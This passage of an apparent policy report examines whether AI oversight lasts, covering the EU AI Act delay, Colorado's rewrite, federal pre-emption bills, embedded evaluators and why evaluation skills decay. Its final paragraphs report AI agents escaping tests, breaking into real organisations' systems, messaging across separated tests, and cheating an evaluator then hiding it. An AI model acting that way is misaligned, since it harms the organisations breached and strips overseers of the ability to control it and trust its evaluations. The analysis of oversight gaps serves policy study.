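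The EU's experience in 2026 supports them in part. Businesses were due to meet the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026. An amending law postponed the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Because the original rules were in a statute, the Commission couldn't drop them without the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments. They agreed to a delay, and the rules survived. But during the delay, the rules would not protect job applicants whom an AI system wrongly rejected.

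Colorado's AI Act suggests that legal form alone does not determine how long oversight lasts. The state legislature passed the broad act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. A presidential order from December 2020 requiring federal agencies to list their uses of AI outlasted two changes of president, although a statute would be expected to last longer than an order.

Whether a rule lasts also depends on who wants it gone. A list of AI systems takes some staff time in each agency but costs technology companies almost nothing. The European and Colorado rules would have been expensive for businesses, so businesses had good reason to lobby against them. A statute makes repeal harder, but may not prevent it when a well-organised group is prepared to push for it.

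Rules are probably also easier to change before companies have to obey them. Lawmakers changed both the European and the Colorado rules at that stage, when the habits and domestic allies that might protect an established rule did not yet exist. Illinois's audit duty and California's two auditing laws will be in this position until 2028 or 2029.

### Whether Washington will override the states

By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no law pre-empting state rules on frontier AI. It had come closest in 2025, when a draft budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

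President Trump's December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the Commission has the power to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

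Federal pressure can work even if EPIC is right about the law. Colorado rewrote its Act while facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, before any court had ruled. In Utah, a bill by Fiefia would have made frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "unfixable", and it died in the senate. Still, state politicians who defy the White House on AI do not necessarily lose elections over it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia, a Republican, went on to beat a sitting senator of his own party in a primary.

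The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The original version would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would not override generally applicable laws, so a nuisance suit like Bonta's would have a better chance of surviving than SB 53. In November Trahan proposed a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

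Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. This makes broad pre-emption less likely, but Democrats still can't pass a strong federal law on their own, because overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Unless Democrats and the president compromise, the state laws will probably stay in force until at least 2029. None of the three speakers on the December panel expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

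A compromise could also leave developers with neither state nor federal oversight for years. OpenAI's proposal would turn the main state requirements into federal law and then pre-empt state law. Khan warns that Congress could pre-empt state law immediately, whereas the federal tests and assessors would take years to build.

Under the same proposal, the federal testing centre CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. It couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI could finish 20 evaluations a year and developers released 30 models, ten would legally reach the public without a completed evaluation. Eight days later, Anthropic published a rival plan in which the government could block or reverse a release. Under that plan, a staff shortage would delay releases, giving developers a reason to lobby for more testers or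 for an end to the requirement.

SB 53 allows a small handover of oversight that is safer because it can be reversed. California can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. If the federal rule later disappears or becomes too weak, the state must withdraw its acceptance, and developers have to report to California again. Broader pre-emption might not be permanent either, because a state law that Congress overrides can usually apply again if the federal law expires, although by then the state may have lost the people who knew how to enforce it.

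### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. With this access, which no state law comes close to matching, an evaluator could read internal messages, follow a training run in progress and notice when staff stopped discussing a problem.

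The evaluators would have no legal authority, however, so they could object to a release but not prevent it. A company could also end the arrangement whenever it became inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues think an evaluator can be independent while working in a company's building if the company neither pays nor directs the evaluator. Rosenbacke and colleagues see voluntary publication as a first step, followed by contracts that let an outsider stop a decision, and eventually by law.

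California's existing law, SB 53, could make the promise somewhat harder to drop. If a developer wrote the evaluators' access into its published safety framework, the law would require it to honour that commitment. To remove the commitment, the developer would have to publish the change and explain it. A determined company could still do so, but the public would know that the evaluators had lost their guaranteed access.

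It is less certain that the evaluators could safely go to the attorney general. SB 53 protects an "employee" who assesses or manages the risk of critical incidents. Someone who works at OpenAI every day but is employed by a separate testing organisation may not qualify, and a confidentiality agreement could discourage them from taking the risk. A short amendment covering embedded evaluators would let them safely go to the attorney general when the company ignores a warning.

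### Why AI overseers lose their skills so quickly

Tests of AI models go out of date within months, whereas an inspector who knew how to check a power plant's scrubber in 2016 could probably still do it in 2020. Many of these tests work by showing what a model can't do. If a model fails to carry out the steps of a simulated cyberattack, evaluators have some reason to think it could not carry out a real one. Once new models pass, evaluators lose that reassurance and need a harder test.

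An office might have 12 useful tests. Each month, new models make one obsolete and the staff write a replacement. If half the staff left, the office would have six useful tests after a year and none after two. If they all left, it would have none after one year. Throughout, the office could keep running its old tests and publishing reports that looked much the same.

Some risks have no accepted test. Khan counts loss of control over a model among them, along with recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of further AI. Because a regulator can't take over a finished method for measuring these risks, it needs people who can help invent one, and those people need access to the newest models.

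Anthropic's search of its own records in 2026 suggests how hard it is to find a breach even with full access. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from their tests, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into the live systems of real organisations. If each incident appeared in a single transcript, an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have had less than a 3% chance of finding any of the four. The auditor would have had to read about 22,000 to have an even chance.

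An overseer also has to understand the evidence it sees. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. By then the agents had been exchanging messages across tests that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. An outside body with no access to either company would have seen no sign of trouble before the disclosures, so it could not have told whether the companies had everything under control.
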